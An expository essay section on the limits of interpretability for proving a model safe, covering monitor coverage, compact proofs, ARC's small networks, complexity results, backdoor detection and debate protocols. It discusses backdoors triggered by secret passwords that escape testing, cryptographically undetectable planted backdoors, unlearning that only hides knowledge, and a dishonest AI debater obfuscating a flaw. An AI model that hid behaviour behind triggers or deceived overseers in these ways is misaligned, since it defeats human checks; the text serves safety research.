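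## Ruling misbehaviour out: coverage, proofs and hardness results

One understandable part can be enough to show that a model misbehaves, as the asthma term was in the pneumonia model. Showing that a model doesn't misbehave requires accounting for every part, every combination of parts that matters, and whatever the explanation leaves out.

Silence from a monitor is limited evidence for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and the monitor never gives false alarms. If the behaviour, when present, had a 50% chance of setting off the monitor during testing, silence lowers the probability to about 5%. If nothing in the tests could have triggered the behaviour, the probability stays at 10%.

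A model can also retain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Developers sometimes train models to forget hazardous knowledge, then check that the models can no longer answer questions about it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had been trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

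Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once saw interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, but he argues against this view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. One reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. Nanda asks how researchers would know that they hadn't missed a deception circuit, and whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%.

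A commenter on the post suggested running only the 99.9% that people understand. One objection in reply was that a feature's exact strength may carry information missing from its label. In the 67-million-weight model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the other 0.1% would still be 67,000 weights. Researchers have failed to fully understand a network with 432 weights (described below).

### Checking every feature

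Some researchers hope to rule out danger by examining every feature in a model, which *Critiques of Interpretability* calls enumerative safety. By the frequency rule described earlier, covering a behaviour that appears once in a billion tokens could take about a billion live features, some 80 times as many as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Reading their labels at one second each would take 32 years without a break.

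AI readers could remove most of that delay, since a thousand copies working in parallel would finish in 12 days. But they would still make mistakes, and at 99% accuracy 10 million labels would be wrong.

Errors also add up when an explanation uses many parts. If each label has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 100 labels in a circuit are right only 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require each label to be right about 99.99% of the time. Real errors probably aren't independent, because faults like absorption affect families of related features. More circuits would then be free of errors, but a circuit with one wrong label would probably have several.

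Ordinary testing has a similar coverage problem. A behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at each token has a 37% chance of never appearing in a billion tokens of tests, and a 5% chance of never appearing in three billion. Testing also covers only the kinds of text the testers use, so it could miss a behaviour triggered by a secret password. Checking every SAE feature may not avoid this limitation, because an SAE learns its features from the activations it is trained on. If the password never appears in the text that produced those activations, the SAE may have no feature for the behaviour.

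In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the more hopeful working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are legible and researchers don't need a dictionary. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. In the last layer of an image model with ordinary architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of neurons were easy to interpret. If this holds generally, researchers would at least have a fixed list of parts and wouldn't have to wonder whether a larger dictionary would have revealed another. They would still have to deal with the exceptions and find out what the neurons do together.

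### Harmless parts and harmful combinations

*Critiques of Interpretability* objects that the risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than single features. For example, an office assistant might have one part that summarises private files and another that sends emails to customers. Both are useful, but together they could leak the files. Likewise, no single input to the parity function reveals anything about its output.

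Checking combinations takes much longer than checking parts. A billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and checking each pair for one second would take 16 billion years. Most pairs never interact, so an investigator could skip nearly all of them, but only with a reliable account of how the features connect. VPD's removal test provides only part of that account.

The evidence may also fit more than one explanation. Meloux and colleagues argue that researchers need to ask whether their data can single one out. If a harmless explanation and a harmful one fit equally well, finding the harmless one doesn't rule out the harmful one.

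### Guarantees from an explanation

A mathematical proof can cover every input and account for the effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much an explanation helps with such a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

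All the models worked in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy. If a proof doesn't use some detail of the model, it assumes the worst case for that detail. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations needed to check it.

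| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, if the model is right on all the simpler inputs that combine 50 and 30 with only 12s or only 7s, it must also be right on the input 50, 12, 7, 30. Using this fact made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

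The next proof is 16 times shorter again, but its guarantee is 25 points lower. It assumes that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number and treats several parts of the computation separately. The averaging step separates a component's average behaviour from its small variations, so the proof is less likely to add up worst cases that can't occur together. Leaving this step out halves the guarantee without saving much work.

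Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs left fewer aspects of the model unexplained, which supports using total description length as a sign of understanding. But many short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simplified attention pattern was closer to the model's real one, so a short explanation must also be faithful to the model to be useful for ruling out misbehaviour.

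Even a good accuracy guarantee may not exclude rare misbehaviour. The 95.3% guarantee allows about 787,000 wrong answers, while the models made about 13,000. These models have so few possible inputs that someone could run them on every case the proof doesn't cover. That isn't possible for a language model, where the remaining 4.7% could include any number of dangerous replies.

Small errors were the main obstacle to better short proofs. The strongest pattern in the attention component was 620 times stronger than the next, so that pattern alone summarized the component very accurately. But when the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the component separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. VPD's removal test had a similar difficulty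 with small errors from many pieces. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out in practice.

### Five hundred neurons as four integrals

The transformers in that experiment had no MLP layers, which are harder to summarise because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to a network with an MLP of 512 neurons. The network adds two numbers modulo 59, like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but they checked the step between by running the MLP on every input.

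Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly with one of four frequencies. Within each group, a neuron's output angle is almost exactly double its input angle, and the angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The neurons in a group therefore act like the rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the area is

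∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The integral runs over a full circle, *k* is the group's frequency, φ is the angle that varies from neuron to neuron, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Four integrals can therefore replace 512 separate descriptions for readers who know what an integral is.

The new account also shortened the proof. Checking every input would take about 1.8 million neuron evaluations, while the bound on the integral's error needs only one pass through the neurons. The real error was 3% to 5%, but the researchers could prove only an upper bound of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They knew that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel but had no quick way to calculate by how much.

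The account was incomplete at first. It implied that the correct answer's lead would almost disappear for certain pairs of inputs, but a formula without this weakness explained 98% of the variance in the model's scores instead of 86%. The difference came from a much weaker secondary frequency in the neurons, which supports the correct answer on just those pairs. Dismissing this frequency as noise would have meant misjudging the model on the inputs where its main mechanism was weakest.

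The pattern also varied between training runs. Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all the neurons the researchers considered. Among those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies. A proof about one network therefore doesn't automatically apply to another with the same design and accuracy.

### A network with 432 weights

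Some even smaller networks lack a comparable account. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has put substantial effort into a 432-weight network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, but has not fully understood it.

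Under ARC's standard for understanding, an explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running examples. Full understanding requires that the total *surprise*, measured in bits, be no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. This total includes both unexplained coincidences in the argument and whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy afterwards. Like description length, this measure penalises explanations that are long lists of separately checked facts.

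ARC's explanation of a ten-weight network shows when such a list is acceptable. The researchers divided the network's inputs into regions where it behaves like a straight-line formula, and checked each region. They estimated an error rate of about one in 13,000, which was very close to the measured rate. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so Hilton wouldn't count using the same method on a much deeper network as understanding it.

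In the 432-weight network, the researchers identified what several neurons compute, such as the largest number so far excluding one recent input. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that was right 99% of the time, but they couldn't turn their descriptions of the neurons into a good estimate of the original network's accuracy. In August 2026, Hilton's talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* proposed the more practical target of estimating accuracy at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation, though even this can be surprisingly hard.

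### Easy and hard questions

Complexity theory helps explain why some models are easier to check than others. A question is easy, in this sense, if the work needed to answer it grows at a moderate (polynomial) rate with the size of the model. For the hard questions here, every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) uses this idea to compare models. It defines one kind of model as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls in an easier class for the first. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan et al., 2024) also compares questions about one input with questions about all inputs. The table gives three examples for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

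| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any input produce this output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the output for one input? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the output for every input? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The most important question for ruling out misbehaviour is whether any input makes a model produce a given output. One can check whether a linear lending model ever approves anyone by setting every fact to its most favourable value. With a tree, one can look for a leaf labelled "approve". But a neural network can encode the rules of a giant Sudoku and output "yes" only for a correct solution, so finding an input that produces "yes" can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

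The second question is how few facts about one applicant are enough to settle the decision. If a linear model refused them, one can list the facts that count most heavily against them until no change to the remaining facts could reverse the decision. With a tree, the chosen facts have to rule out every leaf that leads to approval. Finding the fewest facts that do this is like hiring the fewest people who together have every skill a company needs, which is a well-known hard problem.

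A linear model's individual decisions can be easier to explain than a tree's, but the order reverses when one explanation must cover all applicants. A set of facts that settles every decision must include each fact that ever makes a difference. In a tree, we can find these facts by comparing pairs of leaves. In a linear model, a fact with a small weight matters only if some of the other weights add up to almost exactly the threshold, and finding such a combination can be hard when there are many weights.

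Separate parts can make a broad safety check much faster. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) assesses a model by its largest deviation from a trusted reference model over a wide set of inputs. Suppose both are additive models with eight inputs that can each take ten values. If every combination is possible, there are 100 million to compare. But the difference between the models is also a sum of separate curves, one for each input, so one can find the largest deviation from 80 values.

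### Detecting a backdoor

A backdoor makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies which kinds of model a defender can protect. In its game, an attacker chooses a model, receives a random trigger, and changes the model's answer on that trigger while leaving nearly all other answers unchanged. The defender then receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with its trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

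With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the kind of model is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which such models can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000, a defender will usually succeed against a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, but may do no better than guessing against one that changes one in a thousand. Without needing an explanation of the model, the defender predicts the right answer for an input from random examples, repeats this with new examples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the model's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

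With limited computing time, the answer depends on the kind of model:

- **Models that a program can learn efficiently from examples** also allow an efficient defence.
- **Decision trees of moderate size** allow a very fast one when all inputs are equally likely. It takes no longer than running the tree once.
- **Circuits of moderate size**, which can represent neural networks, have no efficient defence that works for all of them, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption.

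Running a tree once can be enough to detect a backdoor. Suppose the original tree always uses ten yes-or-no questions, and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a billion, or about 1 in 2³⁰. If the altered tree reaches the trigger's answer after *d* questions, every input with the same replies to those questions and the original ten also gets the wrong answer. These inputs make up at least 1 in 2^(10+*d*) of all inputs, so *d* must be at least 20. A defender can therefore flag any input that needs 20 or more questions, without ever flagging the original tree. This check relies only on the tree's structure, so the defender doesn't need to know what the questions mean.

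The defender in this game has a suspicious input to examine. Without one, detecting a backdoor can be impossible in practice. Christiano and colleagues describe earlier work by Goldwasser and others, who used cryptography to plant backdoors in certain models so that no efficient test could tell an altered model from the original, even with access to every weight.

### Easy steps with a hidden flaw

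If a full explanation is too long for people to check, AI systems might help by debating it. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this until a person can judge a single simple step. The person doesn't have to read the whole argument, so debate is an attractive way to use explanations with very many simple parts.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can fail. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Anyone can check whether a particular number is a factor, and the opponent can run a quick test to show that the large number isn't prime. But finding a factor would take far too long, so the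 opponent can't say which interval contains one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also appeared in experiments with debates.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. An AI called the prover divides the claim into smaller ones, and a second AI, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. With ten intervals, the estimator can say that each has a 10% chance of containing the factor. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is will usually pick an interval without it, where the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. After another round like this, the error is at most 0.01. Since the prover's reward depends on the size of the error, hiding the flaw earns very little.

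Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation. The estimator's work grows very quickly with the number of claims in each step, so each step has to be small. An honest prover can win only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

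Their example of a stable argument is that two thirds of studies found a drug effective. Even if a sixth of all the studies were flawed, at least half of them would still count in the drug's favour. A claim that none of 100 parts is dangerous is much less stable, because one false step is enough to overturn it. If each of the 100 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has a 63% chance of being wrong when the errors are independent, and up to 100% when they never coincide.

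That makes the protocol less helpful for ruling out misbehaviour than for many other claims. It takes less work than checking the full argument when there is a very stable way to divide the claim, and there is no obvious way to divide "every part is safe" that stably. The protocol also rejects correct arguments that are too fragile, so an honest AI could fail to show that a safe model is safe.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

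The hardness results show that no efficient method works for every possible network, unless some widely held assumptions are wrong. They don't show how hard it is to check a network produced by ordinary training. The Sudoku network and the cryptographic backdoors are hard to check because someone designed them to be, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce anything similar. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied had one dominant pattern that made most of the brute-force work unnecessary.

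ARC's 432-weight network is better evidence about ordinary models, because nobody designed it to be obscure. It suggests that a network can be very hard to understand fully even without an attacker, though one family of small networks can't establish how common this is. A language model that tries to conceal its aims could be harder to check than an ordinary network or one with a simple planted fault.

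The theorems behind the backdoor defences assume that the trigger is a random draw from ordinary inputs, which isn't true of a password that an attacker chose because nobody would type it by accident. The fast defence for trees also assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is far from true of text.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, which don't have to assume that small unexplained errors combine in the most damaging way. ARC's estimates are of this kind, and they are intended partly to calculate how often a model does something too rare to appear in tests. Such an estimate could quantify the risk of a behaviour without anyone labelling every part of the model, though it wouldn't prove that the behaviour never occurs.
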